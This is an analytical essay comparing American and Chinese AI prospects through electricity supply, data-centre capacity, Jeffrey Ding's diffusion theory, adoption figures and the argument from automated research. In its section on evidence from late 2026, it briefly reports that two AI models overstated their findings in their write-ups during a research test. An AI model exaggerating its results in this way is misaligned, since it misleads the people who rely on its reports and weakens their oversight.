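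The largest American power station can generate about 7 GW, while the biggest training runs may need 10 GW by 2030, so Ostrovsky expects companies to link several data centres by optical fibre and train one model across all of them. China is trying this too. Introl reports that a network opened in December 2025 connects computing centres in 40 cities, and that its builders claim it is 98% as efficient as a single site. Other American companies use data centres abroad, such as the one Microsoft uses at Sines in Portugal, which Epoch AI expects to reach 470,000 H100-equivalents in 2027.

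### Local opposition

Generating power on site can pollute the air nearby. xAI ran gas turbines at its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, reportedly without pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites University of Tennessee researchers who found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

Residents also fear higher bills, but the evidence is mixed. States with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025, because a utility that sells more electricity can spread its network costs over more sales. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Other analysts blame the grid operator's faulty demand forecasts. A large data centre can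 lower bills where the network has spare capacity and raise them where the utility has to expand it.

Gatson counts 16 American projects, worth $64 billion, that local opposition has blocked or delayed. The sum is about a tenth of what the largest technology companies will spend in 2026, and some of those projects have probably gone ahead elsewhere. Some local governments have imposed moratoria on new data centres. By August 2026 opponents were suing to overturn these bans as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap story listed by Faster, Please!. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Leadership Hinges on Grid Expansion as Power Costs Rise* reports that an analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommends splitting the cost of new lines fairly between data centres and households. If companies paid for the lines they need, residents would have one less reason to object.

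### Horinger and the cost of inefficient chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia should be a good example of China's advantage in electricity. It stands among some of the country's largest wind and solar farms, in a region with about a seventh of China's computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They identified four buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI chips and worked out how much heat the equipment could remove. Spinning fans and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were in use. Three were working by August 2026, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

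Those chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents in 2026 | Projected for early 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,100,000 | – |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | None yet | 3,700,000 |
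| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | 250,000 due in December | 2,000,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 141,000 |

By these projections, Horinger will have about 4% of the computing power of the largest American site in early 2028, down from 7%. Its construction has not been especially fast either. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025. Buildings there have taken about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation.

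The four buildings could hold 286 MW of computing equipment, but Epoch AI expects them to hold only 216 MW when all four are running, because about a quarter of the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly empty. The empty racks might partly reflect weak demand rather than a shortage of chips, but more electricity would not fill them in either case.

Horinger also shows why cheap power is worth more in China than in America. Compared with an H100, an Ascend 910C does about three-quarters as much work and an Nvidia Blackwell chip does two and a half times as much. Horinger needs about 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent, nearly three times as much as Blackwell racks. This is an estimate of Huawei's efficiency, because Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from Horinger's power. The table adds a fifth for cooling and other losses and compares the yearly electricity bill at the American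 industrial price and at half that price.

| | Electricity per H100-equivalent a year | Cost at 8.6 cents per kWh | Cost at 4.3 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips at Horinger | 22,100 kWh | $1,900 | $950 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips | 7,900 kWh | $680 | $340 |

Halving the price of electricity saves Huawei $950 a year on each unit of computing, compared with $340 for a company using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But even at the lower price, Huawei pays about 40% more for electricity per unit of computing than an American company using Blackwell chips pays at the higher price.

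Chinese officials seem to treat cheap electricity as a way to support the country's chipmakers. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia pay up to half of a data centre's electricity bill if it uses Chinese chips, according to the website ninetwothree. The subsidy compensates companies for choosing less efficient chips. An operator that wanted the cheapest computing would prefer Nvidia chips with the subsidy, but the condition rules that out.

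### The Gulf states and the Iran war

The Gulf states have plenty of gas, sunshine and money to invest. Their most important AI project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI describes as part of a planned 5 GW campus. The data centre belongs to G42, a local technology company, and OpenAI is to use it. Its first stage should have about three times as much computing power as Horinger. The United Arab Emirates has about 11 million people and generates a tiny fraction of China's electricity, but it can get Nvidia chips.

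The Gulf can get Nvidia's advanced chips only with American permission. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce approved sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state company. American institutions therefore decide how much of their advantage in electricity Gulf firms can use. This makes the Gulf a good test of the sixth premise in the first section, that a country's institutions let its firms use the advantage.

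Hosting the machines would give the Emirates a share of production, but the models and most of the users would be OpenAI's. Norway was in a similar position when foreigners owned its fertiliser works, except that in the Emirates a local company owns the plant and rents it to the foreign one. The Emirates may earn more from their investments than from supplying energy. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, has bought shares in OpenAI. Epoch AI lists G42 among the users of a data centre at Lake Mariner in New York State, so some of the Gulf's computing is done in America.

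The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 made the Gulf a riskier place for data centres, which are hard to protect because they are large, fragile and easy to find. In March Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. The fighting also disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which Qatar uses to export gas. Taiwan buys much of its gas from Qatar and uses gas to generate a large part of its electricity, so the war threatened the power supply of the Taiwanese factories that make most of the world's advanced chips.

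Even a small risk of attack can outweigh the savings from cheap power. In the earlier example, halving the price of electricity saved $490 a year on $40,000 of hardware, or 1.2% of the hardware's price. If building in the Gulf adds more than 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing the equipment, the owner would do better to pay the American price for power. But companies build in the Gulf mainly to get large sites quickly and to raise money from local investors, and the war did not speed up American grid connections. In mid-2026, after the attacks, Epoch AI still projected that Stargate UAE would grow to two million H100-equivalents by 2028.

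### The case that power will decide by 2030

Supporters of the claim can best argue for it by accepting that China is short of chips now. A different resource can become scarce later, and they can point to several ways the United States could next run short of electricity.

Demand may keep growing too fast for the American grid. Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030, not far below the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. If about 22 GW was in the United States, the country would have to add nearly 16 GW of steady supply every year to reach 100 GW. Gas turbines and transformers have waiting lists, and the US imports many of its transformers, some of them from China. Efficiency gains may not limit demand growth as they did in the 2010s, because much of that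 saving came from moving work from inefficient company server rooms to large modern data centres. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, notes that the leading AI labs already use such data centres, so they cannot make that saving again.

China could also get chips suddenly. McGuire estimates that if Washington allowed Nvidia to export three million H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would need 4 to 5 GW of power. China could probably connect them within months, while an American company with the same chips might have to wait or build its own power plant. China's surplus of electricity therefore becomes more useful as it gets more chips.

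Hardware may also become much cheaper, since Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its chip revenue after paying for production. If competition cut the price of the $40,000 hardware to $12,000, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would be about a quarter of the total cost, and halving the electricity price would save 12%. That would be much closer to the situation Xie describes.

These possibilities are realistic, but together they may still not be enough. The previous section gave an optimistic forecast that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about 100 million in 2028. If 72% of Nvidia's chips went to the United States and China had only Huawei's, China would add more computing in a year only if American companies left at least three-quarters of their new chips without power. The companies would sooner install those chips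 in Portugal, Malaysia or the Gulf. Large exports of Nvidia chips to China would change this calculation, but then a change in American policy would be decisive.

Electricity has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of giving China more AI computing power than the United States by the end of 2030. It is much more likely that a power shortage will slow American growth and shrink the lead. If computing power in the United States grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, after four years it would be less than half what it would otherwise have been.

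## Building the best models or using them widely, 2024 to 2026

The United States builds the best AI models but, by Microsoft's count, ranks only 21st in the share of people who use AI. Jeffrey Ding thinks nations gain from a general-purpose technology by using it throughout the economy, so his theory implies that the ranking matters more than the models. Others argue that AI will soon do most AI research, and that the country with the most computing power could then pull so far ahead that slow adoption would hardly matter. By December 2026, AI was getting better at research very quickly but had not shown that it could invent important new methods. The evidence on use is weaker than it looks, because estimates of how many Chinese people use AI differ by a factor of more than four.

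### Ding's theory and its three cases

Ding set out his theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing against what he calls the leading-sector theory, which holds that a nation rises by dominating invention in a few new, fast-growing industries. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that one nation can hardly monopolize all the innovations in something as basic as electricity or computers. Rivals soon have the technology too, and they differ in how quickly they put it to work.

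He attributes the difference in speed to skills. A new general-purpose technology doesn't help a brewery or a bank until engineers adapt it to brewing or banking. To do this in many industries at once, a country needs large numbers of ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant inventors. Engineers with a common training also pass information between the firms that make the technology and the firms that use it, and links between universities and companies keep the training up to date. As a result, productivity rises across the economy, often decades after the invention.

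Ding's first historical case is Britain in the Industrial Revolution. He attributes its lead to the spread of machinery through many trades, helped by organizations such as the mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures to working men. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that English counties with more skilled mechanics had more textile workers.

The second case is the United States before the First World War. Germany had the best chemists and the strongest chemical industry, but American firms applied basic chemical processes across more industries. They also spread the use of machine tools that cut metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. The United States, unlike Germany, overtook Britain in productivity.

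Japan, the third case, is the closest to present arguments about China. The DRAM contest showed how Japan lost its lead in memory chips, but Ding argues that the lead would not have been enough even if it had lasted. Japan's productivity grew about as fast as America's in the industries that produced computers and communications equipment, but far more slowly in the industries that used such equipment heavily. The industries that used the equipment made up a much larger part of Japan's economy, so judging the country by Toshiba and Sony would have been misleading.

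Three cases are few, and the winner in each had many advantages, so Ding also ran statistical tests on a wider set of countries. Across nineteen economies from 1995 to 2020, he found that computers spread further where universities and companies had stronger links in computer science, and he reports similar results from larger groups of countries. The tests support the link he draws from skills to adoption, but they do not show whether adoption decides which great power comes out ahead. The evidence for that link is also limited, because a well-run country is likely to have both good computer science departments and many computers.

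### Why Ding thinks China is weaker at diffusion

Ding argues that most assessments of China count the wrong things, such as patents, scientific papers and research spending. In a 2023 paper on what he calls China's "diffusion deficit", he divided the indicators in a well-known national innovation index into those that measure invention and those that measure adoption. China ranked about 14th on average for invention and about 47th for adoption. He also found that in 2020–21 the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while China had 29.

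Those counts are now several years old, and hundreds of Chinese universities have since opened AI degree courses. Ding's other reason is institutional and should change more slowly. He told China Leadership Monitor that central planning can spread some technologies well, such as high-speed rail, but that small and medium-sized businesses adopt a general-purpose technology only when markets push them to. He expects China to be worse at adopting AI the more it returns to development led by the Communist Party. He cites the precedent of the Soviet Union, which could invent new technologies but was slow to spread them.

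Ding also thinks Washington is wrong to limit chip exports, which he sees as an attempt to monopolise inventions. He would rather the government spent its effort on adoption at home. But countries also need chips to serve AI users, so export controls can slow the spread of AI in China as well as the building of its best models. Ding's own theory therefore gives a reason to expect the controls to have some effect.

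Other observers think China's strength is in using AI. Fortune (2026) published an argument that Chinese firms, which have less capital and fewer advanced chips than American ones, have responded by releasing cheap open models and developing applications quickly, and are "industrializing the use of AI".

### The reviewers' objections and Ding's replies

In October 2025, the journal *Asia Policy* published a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), in which five scholars reviewed the book and Ding replied.

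Daniel Drezner's main objection is that the theory works only in retrospect, because forecasting with it requires knowing which technology will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers have found ways to tell early, such as counting how many different fields of technology have patents that mention an invention. He also offers a simpler check in the China Leadership Monitor interview, where he says that advances in AI are changing electric cars but not the reverse.

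That makes AI a safe choice, but the history of electricity suggests that Drezner has a point. A forecaster in 1890 would have picked electricity as the general-purpose technology of the age. But the research on factories showed that electric motors did little for American productivity until about 1920, well after the United States had caught up with Britain. Ding's account of that period works because he chose machine tools instead, which few people would have done at the time.

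Drezner also observes that if the benefits take decades to arrive, few politicians will have a reason to care, and that the book says little about who wins and loses from adoption. Ding partly agrees, noting that the gains from adoption go to scattered firms, while the gains from supporting one industry go to a few firms that can organise and lobby. He suspects that decentralised countries respond faster to demand for new skills, but leaves that for others to test.

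Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how to recognize a good training system before its outcome is known. Ding concedes that he does not specify what one looks like, and that its form has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees while its purpose has stayed the same. The historian Victor Seow asks whose measurements determine whether a technology counts as widely used, a question that matters a great deal for China.

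David Kang disputes the Japanese case, arguing that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had too few people. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match its total output. Ding replies that he measures national power by combining the size of an economy with its efficiency. By that standard Japan was a serious challenger, because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. China's total output is about 65% of the American level.

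Ding's figures for Japan, 85% of American output per person and 71% of American GDP, cannot both use the same prices. Japan had a little under half as many people as the United States, so the first figure would give it about 40% of American GDP. The 71% reflects the very strong yen of the time, which inflated the dollar value of Japanese output. Japan was therefore much further from overtaking the United States than the 71% suggests, and Kang is right that its failure to do so needs no special explanation. The comparison with China also depends on which prices are used. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, but already larger at the prices people pay in each country.

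The Japanese case still supports Ding on a narrower point. Japanese productivity kept pace in the industries that made computers but lagged in those that used them, and population cannot explain the difference. Kang attributes Japan's long stagnation to complacency and a refusal to reform, and that complacency may have included a failure to reorganise offices and shops around computers.

### Who uses AI

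If Ding is right, how widely a country uses AI should matter more than whether it builds the best models, and use varies greatly between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that writes text or makes images) in a given period.

| Economy | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
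|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% |

In the second quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people using AI rose to 33.0% in the United States, which still ranked 21st, and to 40.6% in South Korea, according to IT Home's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The world average was 18.8%. In an earlier edition of its report, Microsoft (2026) concluded that leading in models and infrastructure does not by itself produce wide use.

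South Korea's experience supports Ding's view that countries can prosper from a technology invented elsewhere. Microsoft credits much of the rise in AI use there to the release of GPT-5, an American model that was far better in Korean than its predecessors. Japan's use grew as American models improved in Japanese. On one general-knowledge test in Japanese, OpenAI's models went from about 50% correct to about 80% between 2023 and 2024. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the timing is consistent with it.

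Microsoft's figure for Chinese use, 16.4% of people aged 15 to 64, is implausibly low. China has roughly 970 million people in that age group, so the figure implies about 160 million users. The research firm QuestMobile counted 382 million monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao in May 2026, and 499 million users of standalone AI apps altogether, according to TechNode (2026). Microsoft also reports that Chinese use rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter, the smallest increase in its table.

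The Chinese government's own count is higher still. Its China Internet Network Information Center estimated that more than 700 million people, over half the population, used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Its estimate for December 2025 was 602 million, or 42.8%, according to Huanqiu.

| Source | What it counts in China | Users |
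|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People aged 15–64 using selected AI products, early 2026 | About 160 million |
| QuestMobile, in TechNode | Monthly users of standalone AI apps, May 2026 | 499 million |
| Official estimate, in Xinhua | Users of any age, mid-2026 | Over 700 million |

Microsoft estimates AI use from data that its own products send back, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in parts of China and that the measure leaves out AI built into other software. Chinese people mostly use Chinese apps on phones, so Microsoft's data probably captures their use least well.

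Microsoft's method seems to undercount Americans too. In an August 2025 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI, while Microsoft's figure for that half-year was 28.3%. Judging by surveys, the two countries are fairly close, with the United States probably somewhat ahead in 2025 and China growing fast. Ding's claim that China adopts more slowly may be true of companies, but the number of people using chatbots does not support it.

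Anthropic's figures don't cover China, where the company does not offer its model Claude, but they help explain differences elsewhere. Anthropic finds that where GDP per person is 1% higher, use of Claude per person is about 0.7% higher, so a country twice as rich as another would use it about 60% more per person. Australia ranks first, using Claude more than six times as much as its population would suggest (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). Claude is one of several competing products and is popular with programmers, so these figures reflect office work better than whole economies. Income explains much of the pattern, and rich countries would be expected to use AI more whether or not they train many engineers.

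### Chatbots and factories

User counts give little information about what people do with AI. In the official Chinese survey, 76% of users asked AI questions and about a third used it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a manufacturer that has redesigned its production line around AI. As with electric motors, most of AI's benefit may come only after such redesigns.

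Evidence on business use in China is thin. People's Daily reports that over 30% of the country's larger manufacturers, those with sales above about $3 million a year, had adopted AI by June 2026. That figure excludes the small businesses where Ding expects trouble. The US Census Bureau found at the end of 2025 that a little under a fifth of American firms used AI, but its survey covers every industry and includes many tiny firms, so the two figures can't show which country is ahead.

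AI has changed software more than any other industry, and this change may weaken Ding's mechanism. According to Microsoft, AI agents submitted 83,000 code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Wei and Solingen asked in the roundtable whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it could drive its own spread. If an AI agent can adapt AI to a brewery, the brewery needs fewer engineers, and a shortage of engineers would matter less. That had not happened on a large scale by early 2026. American employment of software developers rose by 8.5% in 2025 to about 2.2 million, which suggests that companies still needed people to direct the agents.

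### Who earns from AI

Revenue gives a much clearer ranking than use. By the Epoch AI estimate above, China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a separate Epoch AI analysis, those two companies' combined annual revenue rate grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. If the 10% ratio held in August, the six Chinese firms were earning about $10 billion a year.

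That is a small sum for a country with hundreds of millions of users. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* explains that Chinese firms give away access or sell it cheaply to win customers, and earn more from cloud services and project contracts than from subscriptions. The low prices do attract users. The top six models on one global ranking by use were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026).

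Revenue is a poor test of Ding's theory because it depends on price as well as quantity. Suppose Chinese firms charged a fifth of American prices on average. A tenth of the revenue would then mean half as much use. A Chinese factory that pays very little for a good model keeps most of the benefit, and by Ding's reasoning that is a national advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic also earn much of their money abroad, so their revenue doesn't measure how much Americans use AI.

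The United States, however, earns far more AI revenue than any other country. China's share of that revenue is much closer to its share of computing power than to its share of users.

### The argument from automated research

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off very rapid progress. His argument can also be applied to competition between countries.

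1. AI systems learn to do most of what human AI researchers do.
2. A lab can then run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, so its research depends on computing power more than on hiring.
3. Their discoveries produce better AI researchers, which speed up the next round.
4. Rivals with fewer chips run fewer AI researchers, and cannot copy what the leader keeps private.
5. The leader's AI becomes capable enough to decide which country is strongest before wider use of ordinary AI has paid off elsewhere.

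This is an argument from technical advantage, with computing power as the input. If all five steps hold, Ding's theory fails, because there would be no long period in which countries have much the same technology and compete to spread it.

The third step depends on how fast good ideas run out. Let r be the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If a lab has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research, then:

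time to double total research = time the previous doubling took × 2^(1 − r)

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. With r at 0.7, each takes 23% longer, and the acceleration fades even though AI is doing the work. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024 and found values both above and below 1. New chips would keep progress going in either case, but through ordinary growth in computing power rather than the feedback the argument depends on.

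Experiments could stall the process. An AI researcher can think and write code quickly, but it still has to train models to test its ideas, and that takes chips. If experiments take up half the time in a research project and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the project runs only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the other half took no time, the project would run only twice as fast. This limit slows everyone, but it hurts a country with few chips the most, so it weakens the third step and strengthens the fourth.

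A lack of research judgement is another possible obstacle. Good researchers need fewer chips because they can guess which experiments are worth running, and a million mediocre AI researchers might waste their chips on poor experiments.

In the past, rivals have most often caught up at the fourth step, by learning the leader's methods. If American labs stopped publishing and kept their best models for their own use, Chinese labs would learn less from them. If Chinese labs then advanced at two-thirds of the American pace, the gap of about six months would grow by four months a year, to nearly two years by the end of 2030.

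### The evidence of late 2026

AI is now doing long technical tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in November 2026 that the length of software task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models have since reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. If the trend continued, they would reach a month of human work in the autumn of 2027 and a year in late 2028. METR's tasks have answers that someone can check, but much research does not.

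According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use has recently been doubling roughly every month. This doesn't measure how much research they get from the agents.

The best evidence on judgement comes from *TasteVal*, an October 2026 study by Jaffe and Sherburn. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the study tested judgement separately from programming. Opus 5.5 matched the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts with less than half the computing. This 2.3-fold efficiency advantage had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

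If the result holds in real labs, it would also loosen the limit that experiments place on overall speed. In the earlier example, cutting the time for experiments by a factor of 2.3 would raise the overall speed from 1.8 times to about 3.7 times. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a lab's most expensive experiments are far larger than any in such a study. Chinese labs would also benefit from AI with good judgement, perhaps more than American labs, because Chinese labs have fewer chips to waste.

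Epoch AI's test, published the same month, was much less encouraging for the argument. Models had to invent a training method to match one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are little evidence that they can invent one.

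The two tests probably measure different abilities. *TasteVal* measures how well a model chooses among experiments on a defined problem, while Epoch AI asked for an idea that nobody had given the model. The tests also used different models, and abilities were doubling every few months, so results from a model released in the summer are weak evidence about one released in the autumn. Most likely, AI already speeds up most research, which is routine, but remains poor at producing the rare ideas that matter most. It could still widen the American lead, because human researchers would supply the ideas and AI would test them faster.

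The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, drew a stronger conclusion. In November 2026, all the forecasters behind its latest update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Shortly before, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Forecasts that change this much in a few months could change back, but METR's figures and *TasteVal* point in the same direction.

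### What each account implies for 2030

Ding expects the benefits of a general-purpose technology to take decades, so his theory implies that little will have changed by 2030, eight years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors took about forty years to transform American factories, though Norway's manufacturing switched to electricity in about fifteen. AI is spreading much faster than either. Anthropic (2026) estimated that, at the current pace, use of Claude per person would be equal across the American states within two to five years. But redesigning a company takes much longer than starting to use a chatbot, which people can do in an afternoon.

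| By the end of 2030 | Ding's theory | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models | Still months, and not very important | Well over a year, and growing |
| Productivity | Small gains, largest where companies have reorganised around AI | Large gains, first in the country with the most computing power |
| Profits | Mostly in the industries that use AI | Mostly in a few AI companies |
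| China | Strong models, held back by slow adoption in small firms | Far behind, however widely it uses AI |

The United States leads China in 2030 under both accounts, so an American lead would not show which is right. Countries that use AI heavily without building the best models would provide better evidence. If productivity in Singapore or South Korea grew unusually fast while they relied on American models, that would support Ding's theory. If American companies kept their best systems for themselves and those countries fell behind despite using whatever they could buy, that would support the argument from automated research.

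Over so short a period, computing power is the better guide to which country builds the best models. There is about an even chance that the best American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones, will be more than a year apart by the end of 2030. Much depends on whether American labs can keep their methods secret, which they have not managed so far.
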